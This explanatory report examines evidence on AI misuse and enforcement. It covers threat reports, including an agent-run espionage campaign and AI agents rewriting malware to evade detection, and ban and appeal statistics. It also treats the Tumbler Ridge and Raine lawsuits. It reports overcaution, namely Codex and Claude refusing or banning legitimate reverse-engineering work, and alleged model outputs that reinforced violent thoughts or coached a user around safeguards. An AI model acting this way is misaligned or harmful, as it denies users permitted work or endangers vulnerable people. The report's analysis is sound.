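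Two larger, similar collections are updated continuously. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, and its editors group reports about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both are good sources on what kinds of harm have occurred, but not on how common each kind is.

Databases of AI misuse built from news reports can misrepresent how common each kind of misuse is, because journalists choose stories for their interest. Suppose chatbots help with 1,000 romance scams and ten fake videos of politicians, and newspapers report two of the scams and eight of the videos. A database of those reports would contain four times as many videos as scams, although scams were 100 times as common. Victims of romance scams are often ashamed, and few know that a chatbot wrote the messages,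 so these cases probably go unreported very often.

Trends are just as hard to interpret, because the number of entries can rise when misuse grows, when editors become more interested in AI, or when people learn to recognize AI-generated material. Incidents also vary in size, so one entry might describe a single forged photograph and another the millions of images that Grok posted in January 2026.

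Press reports may also depend on the providers. For example, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) relays what OpenAI's investigators had found. A database that includes such articles gains entries but no independent evidence. If every provider stopped publishing investigations, the number of entries might fall even if misuse continued unchanged.

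### Three investigations

Providers' threat reports give far more detail than usage statistics or news databases. They describe a few offenders closely, including how they operated and sometimes how the company found them.

In February 2026, OpenAI described an operation it named "No Bell", which it began investigating after a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles and posts about African politics that praised Russia and criticized Ukraine and the West. Some of the posts appeared on Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets. Many of the articles appeared on real African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI's investigators searched the university's library and Norway's national research database and found no record of him. A photograph said to show Godsin matched the profile of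 a law student in St Petersburg.

Meta banned the pages and OpenAI banned the account. The user had regularly used the model to write English prose, sometimes asking it to avoid em-dashes so that the text would look less like AI writing. The invented expert and the fake news pages are much older tricks, and they probably did more than the prose to get the articles published.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a second case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group, labeled GTG-1002, targeted the computer systems of about 30 organizations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to freely available hacking software. Claude ran commands, interpreted the results and chose the next step, which is much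 of the work a human hacker would normally do. Anthropic disrupted the campaign and later began developing ways to detect this kind of long, automated activity.

The third is a set of thefts from 2026 that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

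The thieves also stole API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI model. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The victim paid for the computing, and the attacks appeared to come from the victim's account. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and contacted the authorities, other companies and victims.

### What the reports leave out

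Anthropic states that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they cannot show what most offenders do. It also does not explain what first drew its attention to some groups, including a Russian espionage operation it labels GTG-20006. Withholding this may be wise, since offenders also read these reports, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the company's detectors work or it found these groups by luck.

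Investigators also have to decide how far to believe what an offender types. For example, the Chinese user wrote status reports on the campaign against Japan's prime minister, and someone reporting to a boss has reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI therefore searched for the campaign online and found the hashtag the user had named, on accounts created at about the right time. The campaign appeared to be real but tiny. Its videos had fewer than ten views each, and most of the tweets had no reactions.

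Outside evidence sometimes supports a provider's account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) reported that accounts in Russia were promoting a supposed Israeli think tank whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers, who had no obvious reason to take OpenAI's side, said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates.

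Such confirmation matters more when a provider has a stake in the subject. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, probably in China, that generated comments blaming rising electricity prices on AI data centers, which OpenAI needs. The operation may well have existed as described, and OpenAI calls the underlying debate legitimate, but readers could easily conclude that ordinary opponents of data centers were foreign agents.

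An operation's success is an unreliable measure of the model's contribution. A pro-Russian network generated seven tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Since the same model wrote all the tweets at the same time, audience size is a much better explanation for the difference than writing quality.

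The newest large case is a Russian operation in Latin America called "Dark Clark", which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described on October 8, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI placed it in Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that those employees, not an AI model, seem to have produced much of what the center published.

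### Several models and a partial view

OpenAI concluded in February that offenders combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several models. In one of its cases, the "No Bell" user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use in Google's Gemini and had it modify a picture that Gemini had apparently made. In another, the Chinese campaign used locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. In Anthropic's September report, a French-speaking hacktivist had AI agents check findings that came from different models.

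It is unknown how often people split a harmful project between models from different providers. In one case, OpenAI learned that a user was also using Gemini only because the user mentioned it and uploaded its output. Someone who kept the two models separate would look to each provider like a customer with one modest project, so the published cases probably understate how common the practice is.

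The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, Anthropic's data would understate what the most capable attackers do. This is plausible, though at least one state-sponsored group, GTG-1002, was willing to use a closely monitored service.

Each company sees only part of an operation, so a tip from another company can be very useful. OpenAI could see the drafts for the fake news pages, but it needed a tip from Meta, which could see only the pages, to start looking. WhatsApp also provided the tip in the Poipet scam. OpenAI and Anthropic pass their own findings to other companies and the authorities.

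Some of the sharing is public. Anthropic's September report lists technical traces of the attacks, such as internet addresses and Telegram group names, so that other organizations can search their own records for them. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described GTG-20006's hotel Wi-Fi attack, in which guests' devices connected to servers run by the spies. The two accounts together are stronger evidence than either alone.

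These traces are useful only for a limited time. GTG-20006 used disposable servers, so an address that identified the group in June might belong to somebody harmless by August. Stolen keys cause a different problem because the trace leads to the victim. If Anthropic told another provider only that a company's account had launched attacks, that provider might cut off a business whose keys had been stolen. To be useful, the shared information has to include who was probably using the account.

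Private tips also depend on a company noticing something, deciding that it matters and knowing whom to call. Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft have specialists for this, but a small firm that resells access to a model may have none.

### Whether AI mostly speeds up old methods

Many early accounts of AI-assisted crime concluded that AI made familiar methods faster without creating new ones. The influence operations largely fit that description, but it is less clear whether the cyber cases of 2025 and 2026 do.

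*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and compares each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. About 69% of the offenders used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others inside a network. Most were preparing attacks and used Claude to save programming time.

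All 13,873 actions that the researchers recorded matched something in the catalog, but this is weak evidence that the methods were old. The researchers built their dataset by matching actions to the catalog, which has no entry for an AI agent that plans and carries out a whole attack. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more. GTG-1002 was exceptional because Claude linked the techniques together with little human help, which a count of techniques cannot capture.

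Guru and colleagues also report that the share of offenders with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds up the offender's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so a high score does not mean the attack worked. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, a tiny fraction of those the company bans. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The increase is concerning, but it does not measure how fast cybercrime is growing.

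Individual cases provide stronger evidence of change. GTG-20006 stole passwords, sent phishing emails and spied on diplomats, as espionage groups have done for decades. But it also had AI agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Programmers have always done this by hand, which gave defenders some time after each new detection before the malware could evade them again. Defenders would lose much of that time if software can do the work overnight.

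Other offenders used Claude to find weaknesses that nobody had documented. A group in China, including two undergraduates, searched continuously for flaws in network equipment and found more than a dozen possible new ones in one month. The French-speaking hacktivist, apparently working alone and on stolen API keys, used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign management platform.

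Searching for flaws is also an old method, but at some point it stops being useful to say that AI only made it faster. If one person can do in a month what previously required a team of specialists, more people can attempt it, and targets once too minor to justify the effort become worth attacking.

CyberScoop summarized Anthropic's September report as showing that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. The evidence does not fully support that, because some of the people involved were not beginners. Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, an established Russian espionage group. The Chinese students were studying computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company. However, Guru and colleagues find that an offender's technical skill is only weakly related to the rest of the risk score (a correlation of 0.28), which suggests that less skilled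 people can also get substantial help.

Nobody has observed what the same offenders would have achieved without AI. In one ShinyHunters case, an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Skilled criminals have sometimes moved quickly without AI, so judging whether AI sped up this attack would require comparing it with similar attacks from before these tools existed. It would be better still to compare the same group's attacks before and after it adopted AI.

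Anthropic's September cases also involve its less capable models. The company found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, which it attributes partly to their safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it has detected.

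## Bans, appeals and wrongful suspensions in the published figures

Every six months, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. OpenAI's main disclosure page, *Trust & transparency*, lists government requests for user data and child safety reports, but not bans or appeals. Anyone who wants to know how often a provider bans the wrong person therefore has to start with Anthropic's numbers.

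In this table, the overturn rate is the number of overturned bans divided by the number of appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturn rate | Overturned bans as a share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
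| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans in late 2024, an overturn rate slightly above 4%. The rate then stayed near 3% for a year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals grew about as fast, but overturned bans grew almost 25-fold, raising the overturn rate to about 11%. Anthropic does not explain the surge in bans or the higher overturn rate.

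Anthropic's stated grounds for bans changed too early to explain the jump in the overturn rate. In August 2025, the company mentioned only violations of its usage policy. In January 2026, it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. It is unclear whether the company had started counting more bans or was only describing them more fully. The new wording already applied to the second half of 2025, when the overturn rate was still 3.3%.

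The 10.6% overturn rate may also be lower than the success rate among decided appeals, because it may include appeals that were still pending. Someone who appeals in late June may get an answer in August, and Anthropic doesn't say how many appeals were undecided when it counted.

### How many bans were mistakes

Anthropic overturned 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026. Treating this figure as the share of bans that were wrong assumes that every wrongly banned user appealed and that reviewers decided every appeal correctly.

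A critic could get a far worse estimate from the same numbers by assuming that Anthropic was wrong just as often about the people who didn't appeal. Reviewers sided with the user in 10.6% of appeals, so on that assumption Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months.

The critic's figure is nearly 29 times the defender's only because they make different assumptions about the 11 million accounts whose owners never appealed. Many of those owners probably had no case. A spammer who used software to open 5,000 accounts has little reason to write 5,000 appeals when opening new accounts is easier. Someone who used Claude from an unsupported country was banned correctly under the rules, so an appeal would be pointless.

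If 9 million of the banned accounts were fakes of this kind, all the appeals would have come from the owners of the other 2.4 million. If 10.6% of those 2.4 million bans were wrong, there would be about 250,000 wrongful bans rather than 1.2 million. The 9 million is an invented figure, and nobody outside Anthropic can replace it with a real one because the company does not publish a breakdown of its bans by reason.

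Not all accounts that break the rules are throwaways. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from Anthropic's stock market filing that customers who broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of those customers were presumably paying a lot. However, Anthropic may not have banned everyone included in the estimate.

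Innocent users also have reasons not to appeal. A student who loses a free account can switch to another chatbot in a minute. Others may miss the email or assume that nobody will read their appeal.

Reviewers also make mistakes in both directions. If they wrongly accepted 2% of the appeals from people who had broken the rules, about 7,000 of the 42,000 overturned bans would have been correct. If they rejected some deserving appeals, those wrongful bans would appear in the statistics as correct.

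The next table shows how much the answer depends on these unknowns. The first two columns are assumptions, and a further simplifying assumption is that reviewers never reinstate an offender.

| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
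| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5% | 100% | 1.2 million | 10.6% |

The top row is almost certainly too low, because some people always give up. The bottom row is probably too high, because it assumes that innocent people appeal no more often than spammers do. But the total could exceed 1.2 million, reaching 2.4 million if innocent users appealed that rarely and reviewers also rejected half of their appeals.

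Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. If they found that 2% of 2,000 sampled bans were wrong, the margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. This would narrow the range to roughly 160,000 to 300,000 wrongful bans, provided the reviewers were right. Neither Anthropic's transparency hub nor OpenAI's page reports such a check.

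### Counts of child abuse reports

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish how many reports they send to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079.

Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. It does not require them to search for it, so a company that searches more thoroughly will usually report more. A high total can therefore reflect a serious problem, a diligent company or a large number of users.

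OpenAI's total is about eight times Anthropic's, but that ratio does not measure the relative danger of their products or the relative vigilance of the companies. Anthropic's page gives no user count to compare with ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025. The companies also scan different traffic. Anthropic describes scanning on its own apps, while OpenAI's scanner also checks images from business customers with zero data retention.

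Most of Anthropic's reports concern images that investigators already knew about. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, and a classifier for unfamiliar material produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. The three figures add up to 14,825, which is 254 short of the published total, and Anthropic does not explain the difference.

Comparisons over time are also unreliable. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, then 613, then 5,005, before switching in 2026 to counting reports, which are a different unit. At OpenAI, reports slightly outnumber pieces of content, so some reports must contain no file of their own. Between August 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic also added classifiers to its description of how it finds such material, which had previously covered only hash matching. The company's total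 has risen 36-fold since 2024, but better detection may account for a good part of the increase.

### OpenAI's European data

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows that comparing companies' moderation data still depends a lot on how each company fills in the DSA's standard template, even though the template should make comparison easier.

OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of service. If a user gets three warnings and then loses the account, the data would apparently show three suspensions and a termination, though the user lost access only once. Dividing complaints by "suspensions" would give a misleadingly low complaint rate, because people who have only been warned have much less reason to complain.

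One piece of content can also produce several entries. If OpenAI removes a published GPT and closes its owner's account, it counts two actions. In the figures for speed, a median of "0 hours" means that OpenAI took between one and 30 minutes. The median for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, so a subcategory with three cases counts as much as one with 3,000.

The law also requires error rates. OpenAI's report for 2024 has a section headed "Indicators of accuracy and possible rate of error", but it gives no error rate there. In that section, OpenAI describes how it supervises reviewers and says that a new version of its moderation classifier scored 42% better on an internal test, which measured how well the classifier combines recall with precision across all possible thresholds. Without the starting score, readers can't tell whether the new version is good or still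 mediocre. The 42% figure also doesn't show how many people lost their accounts by mistake.

The two companies also report on different services. OpenAI's 2025 data cover ChatGPT, its search function, the GPT store, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. Anthropic reports on only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the template "is not always suitable" for such a service. Both reports cover only activity in the EU.

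### Documented mistakes

Individual cases show how wrongful bans happen, though not how common they are. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records the incident as lasting two hours and 42 minutes. According to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), which preserves the company's timestamped updates, staff were still repairing subscriptions and credits three hours after OpenAI had declared the problem resolved. The company restored the accounts and emailed the users, but it has not said how many were affected or what caused the fault.

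Later that month, a different error cancelled a small number of users' subscriptions but did not close their accounts. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) gives little detail beyond its title.

In the June 5 incident, OpenAI found and reversed the mistake itself, so the affected users didn't need to appeal. An appeals count could miss such an error completely, however many people it affected.

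A case from October involved judgment rather than a technical fault. A security researcher who posts as log4j had used OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, to reverse engineer a 2025 Samsung television, working out how its software functions without the source code. On October 23, two days after log4j described the project online, OpenAI closed the account, which held about $500 in credit, for "Cyber Abuse". These details come from 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

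OpenAI restored the account on November 3, after 11 days, and apologized by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email did not mention reverse engineering or explain what caused the mistake. By then, people had argued loudly about the ban in public, so it is impossible to tell whether an ordinary appeal from an unknown user would have had the same result.

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports similar trouble among Codex users, who received warnings or restrictions after asking for help with hardware or their own code. Claude's programming tool refused comparable requests. Some of these people were trying to revive gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned, or to rid their televisions of advertising that tracked them.

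Koebler sees AI companies protecting other large companies from their customers. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, said the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries", and that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. For OpenAI, Gogineni's explanation fits better. Removing ads from a television and breaking into it both start with taking its software apart, so a detector will easily confuse the two. OpenAI also reversed the ban, which would be odd if it had meant to forbid the practice. Neither point covers Anthropic, which has made no comparable statement in these accounts.

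A larger set of complaints, from November, is much harder to assess. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected posts from people who said OpenAI had closed their accounts, in some cases without an email. Many of the accounts had reportedly been used to resell free API credit, share team subscriptions or pass Codex access on to others. Some owners denied this and said they had only used ChatGPT themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified, and OpenAI had made no statement when 机器之心 published.

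If the posts are accurate, most of these bans were for commercial violations such as reselling, not for fraud or violence. They would still count toward any published total of banned accounts. Some users also lost saved chats, so even a ban that OpenAI later reversed could be expensive for a freelancer with half-finished client work.

### What European law offers a banned user

Under Article 17 of the DSA, a service that stores users' content must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts that content or closes the user's account over it. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools and how the user can challenge the decision. The requirement does not apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

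Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the process may not be fully automated. Under Article 21, the user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with that body in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding.

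It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, a separate legal category. A user whose published GPT disappears from OpenAI's store has a fairly clear claim to these rights because the store resembles a platform. Someone who loses an account over a private conversation has a weaker claim. OpenAI's statement that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions under Article 20 does not settle the question.

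External dispute bodies have so far worked mainly on social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the services it covers as Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, none of which is a chatbot. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, reports that the centre received 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. Just over half were within its scope, and account suspensions were among the most common subjects.

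According to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, the centre issued "default decisions" in more than 7,000 cases without being able to review the content. It sided with the user in 59% of the roughly 3,000 cases where it could review the content. User Rights, another dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded.

These rates are far above Anthropic's 10.6%, but they don't show that Anthropic's reviewers are too strict. The disputes involve different companies and rules, and people who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than average. The rates do suggest that independent reviewers may disagree with a company quite often when they can see the same evidence.

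That condition would be hard to meet for chatbots. A disputed Facebook post was usually public, and the user can often supply a copy, but a chatbot ban may rest on months of private chats across several accounts and on signals the provider refuses to disclose. The user would have to let strangers read the conversations, and the provider would have to disclose enough of its reasoning for them to judge the ban.

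### The argument over unexplained bans

Many users object less to the rules than to not being told how they broke them. Grimm (2026) examines this in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* through personal experience with Twitter, Pinterest and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. The title refers to a Kafka story in which a machine carves the broken law into the condemned man's body. Grimm uses "stochastic penal colony" to describe automated punishment, imposed outside the courts, that routinely denies people a hearing, freedom to act, dignity, or a neutral and trustworthy judge.

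In July 2022, Grimm's first request to DALL-E 2 was for a painting of a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon, an artist known for his popes and crucifixions. The system refused, with a message that the request "may not" follow the content policy and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. The message did not identify which of the policy's eleven broad categories of forbidden content applied. These categories included anything political, shocking or related to health.

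Grimm objects that OpenAI used the first sentence of the warning to admit it might be mistaken and the second to threaten to close the account anyway. Posts on a DALL-E forum suggested that users who experimented to find the limits would be banned if they received a few dozen warnings in quick succession. The problem persists, because a provider looking for attackers who keep rewording a forbidden request may also catch a confused person trying to find an acceptable wording.

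The study is thin evidence about current practice because it describes one person's encounter with a system from 2022, OpenAI did not suspend that person, and Grimm claims no statistical certainty. It is more useful as an analysis of what a warning should contain, especially in its comparison with Twitter. In October 2021, Twitter locked Grimm's account over a tweet that wished for the execution of oil executives. Twitter named the exact rule, and Grimm found the written policy clear and sensible. But this explanation was of little use without someone to read Grimm's reply. The appeal form allowed only about as many characters as a tweet, the rejection email was a template that nobody had filled in, and a second appeal went unanswered for three weeks.

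*Petition Calls for Anthropic to Implement Fair Account Ban Appeals Process*, by gck1, summarizes a similar campaign by Anthropic's users for manual review of bans, fair appeals and the restoration of legitimate accounts. A petition attracts people who feel wronged, so it can't show how many of them were wrongly banned.

The main argument for saying little about a ban is that details help people evade detection, which is also the argument for keeping secret how providers link accounts. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic says that persistent offenders "continuously test our safeguards". Even naming the message that triggered a ban could help someone who had sent 200 variations learn which ones went unnoticed.

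This is a good reason to conceal how a detector works, but a weaker reason to conceal which rule the user broke. A scammer already knows about the scam, but someone like the bank's trainer needs at least the rule and the approximate date of the conversation to write a sensible appeal. The notice log4j received gave a category, "Cyber Abuse", but apparently not the activity OpenAI had in mind. A line saying that the ban concerned work on television software would have told a genuine attacker almost nothing, and it would have given log4j a specific claim to answer.

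Providers could also vary how much detail they give by account. A day-old account that resembles hundreds of others might get only the name of the rule, while a customer of two years could get the date and a description of the conduct. People using stolen or resold accounts would sometimes exploit this. But long-time users tend to have the most to lose from a wrongful ban, and their history gives reviewers far more to check an explanation against.

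## Case records: flagged conversations that preceded deaths

In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account over violent conversations. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The closure would look like a success in a count of bans. A letter from OpenAI, dozens of lawsuits and several court filings now make it possible to trace the account through every stage of enforcement, which no published statistic allows.

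### What OpenAI has admitted about Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 16 days after the attack (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

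The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who come back, including those banned for violent activity, but it missed this account. The company found the second account only when the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

The attacker was Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), she killed her mother and younger brother at home on February 10, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She injured about two dozen other people.

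O'Leary also wrote that under its newer criteria OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if it discovered the account today. In April, chief executive Sam Altman apologized to the town for not having alerted the police. These are large concessions, but they don't amount to admitting legal fault, because a company can regret a decision and change its rules while maintaining that the decision was reasonable under the old ones.

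### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on April 29, accusing it of negligence and supplying a defective product. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely injured. It says that OpenAI's system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", and that the safety team urged managers to notify the authorities.

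Students, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on September 2. Their main new allegation, according to Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, is that investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.

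One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and denied that politics or public relations played any role. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

The statement that Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. The *Wall Street Journal* had separately reported that staff debated alerting the police before the company decided against it. A debate is less damaging than executives rejecting a recommendation from trained investigators, but some people at OpenAI evidently took the idea seriously. Who made the decision, and why, is still disputed.

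### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI first argued that British Columbia's courts should hear the cases. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company filed dozens of motions to that effect in September, saying that the shooting involved the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. That is a fair point about where the witnesses are, and it also directs attention to other institutions that might have stopped the shooter. But the provincial government itself sued OpenAI in San Francisco within days, as Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported on September 22.

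According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), OpenAI's answer to the substance of the claims became public on December 7, in a less redacted version of a motion to dismiss that it had filed weeks earlier. OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to alert the police, because it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports. It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, and says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

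The 1,800 refusals are weaker evidence in OpenAI's favor than they seem. Without the total number of prompts, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT refused nearly every dangerous request or only a small share of them. That many refusals to one person are also a strong warning sign. It is unclear how many occurred on the second account, but if many did, OpenAI's software missed a banned user who was repeatedly triggering the model's safeguards.

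OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent material easier to obtain. It says that after several cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, the stricter replies worked as intended on ChatGPT and may have led her to switch to a competitor. This does not necessarily contradict the plaintiffs' account of what ChatGPT wrote at other times. The magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September that the chatbot had given her advice on getting around its safeguards.

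The two sides' accounts of each stage differ most on the human review.

| Stage | What OpenAI says | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, June 2025 | An automated system found the account | The system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Human review | The company did not identify credible and imminent planning | Investigators found a credible threat and wanted to tell the police |
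| Action | It banned the account and made no referral | Executives overruled the investigators |
| Second account | Its software missed the account, which it found after the attack | OpenAI failed to act when she returned |
| The model's replies | ChatGPT refused over 1,800 times | The model GPT-4o reinforced her violent thoughts |

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to seal the conversations that the plaintiffs quote. Neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Corley allowed narrow redactions, including weapons guidance, and set December 8 for filing the rest publicly. Only the complete logs could show whether the plaintiffs quoted selectively, and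 those are not public while the parties negotiate. Corley has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the conversation continued anyway.

OpenAI answered on November 25, 2025. According to Particle News' *OpenAI disputes liability in teen suicide case*, the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and pointed to risk factors that predated Raine's use of it. It said ChatGPT had shown him more than 100 crisis prompts and that he had misused the service. It also invoked Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The family's lawyers cited chats in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged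 him from seeking help.

Both sides' counts may be correct. Software can flag hundreds of messages while the chatbot repeatedly suggests a crisis line and, between those suggestions, continues a conversation that makes things worse. A hundred crisis prompts could be a sign of care, or they could mean that OpenAI's product detected the same danger a hundred times and had no stronger response available.

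The misuse argument is awkward for OpenAI because rules about self-harm exist to protect people like Raine. If his breaking those rules counts against his family's claim, the rules mainly protect the company. The Section 230 argument has a different weakness, because ChatGPT wrote its half of the conversation.

Edelson PC, which represents Tumbler Ridge families and the Raines, has brought many of these cases and advertises that it has filed more "cutting-edge" suits against AI companies than any other firm (Edelson PC, 2026). The firm's involvement is no reason to disbelieve the complaints, but a complaint presents evidence selected by one side, and similarities between cases may partly come from their having the same lawyers.

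### Failures of detection, action and design

When detection fails, the company never learns about a dangerous user. OpenAI's software missed Van Rootselaar's second account, so no reviewer could judge it.

A failure to act is a case where the company has a warning and does too little about it. OpenAI had found her first account, and a person had reviewed it. If the Raine complaint is accurate, OpenAI's software also detected his distress many times. A better detector would not have added to the warning OpenAI had in either case.

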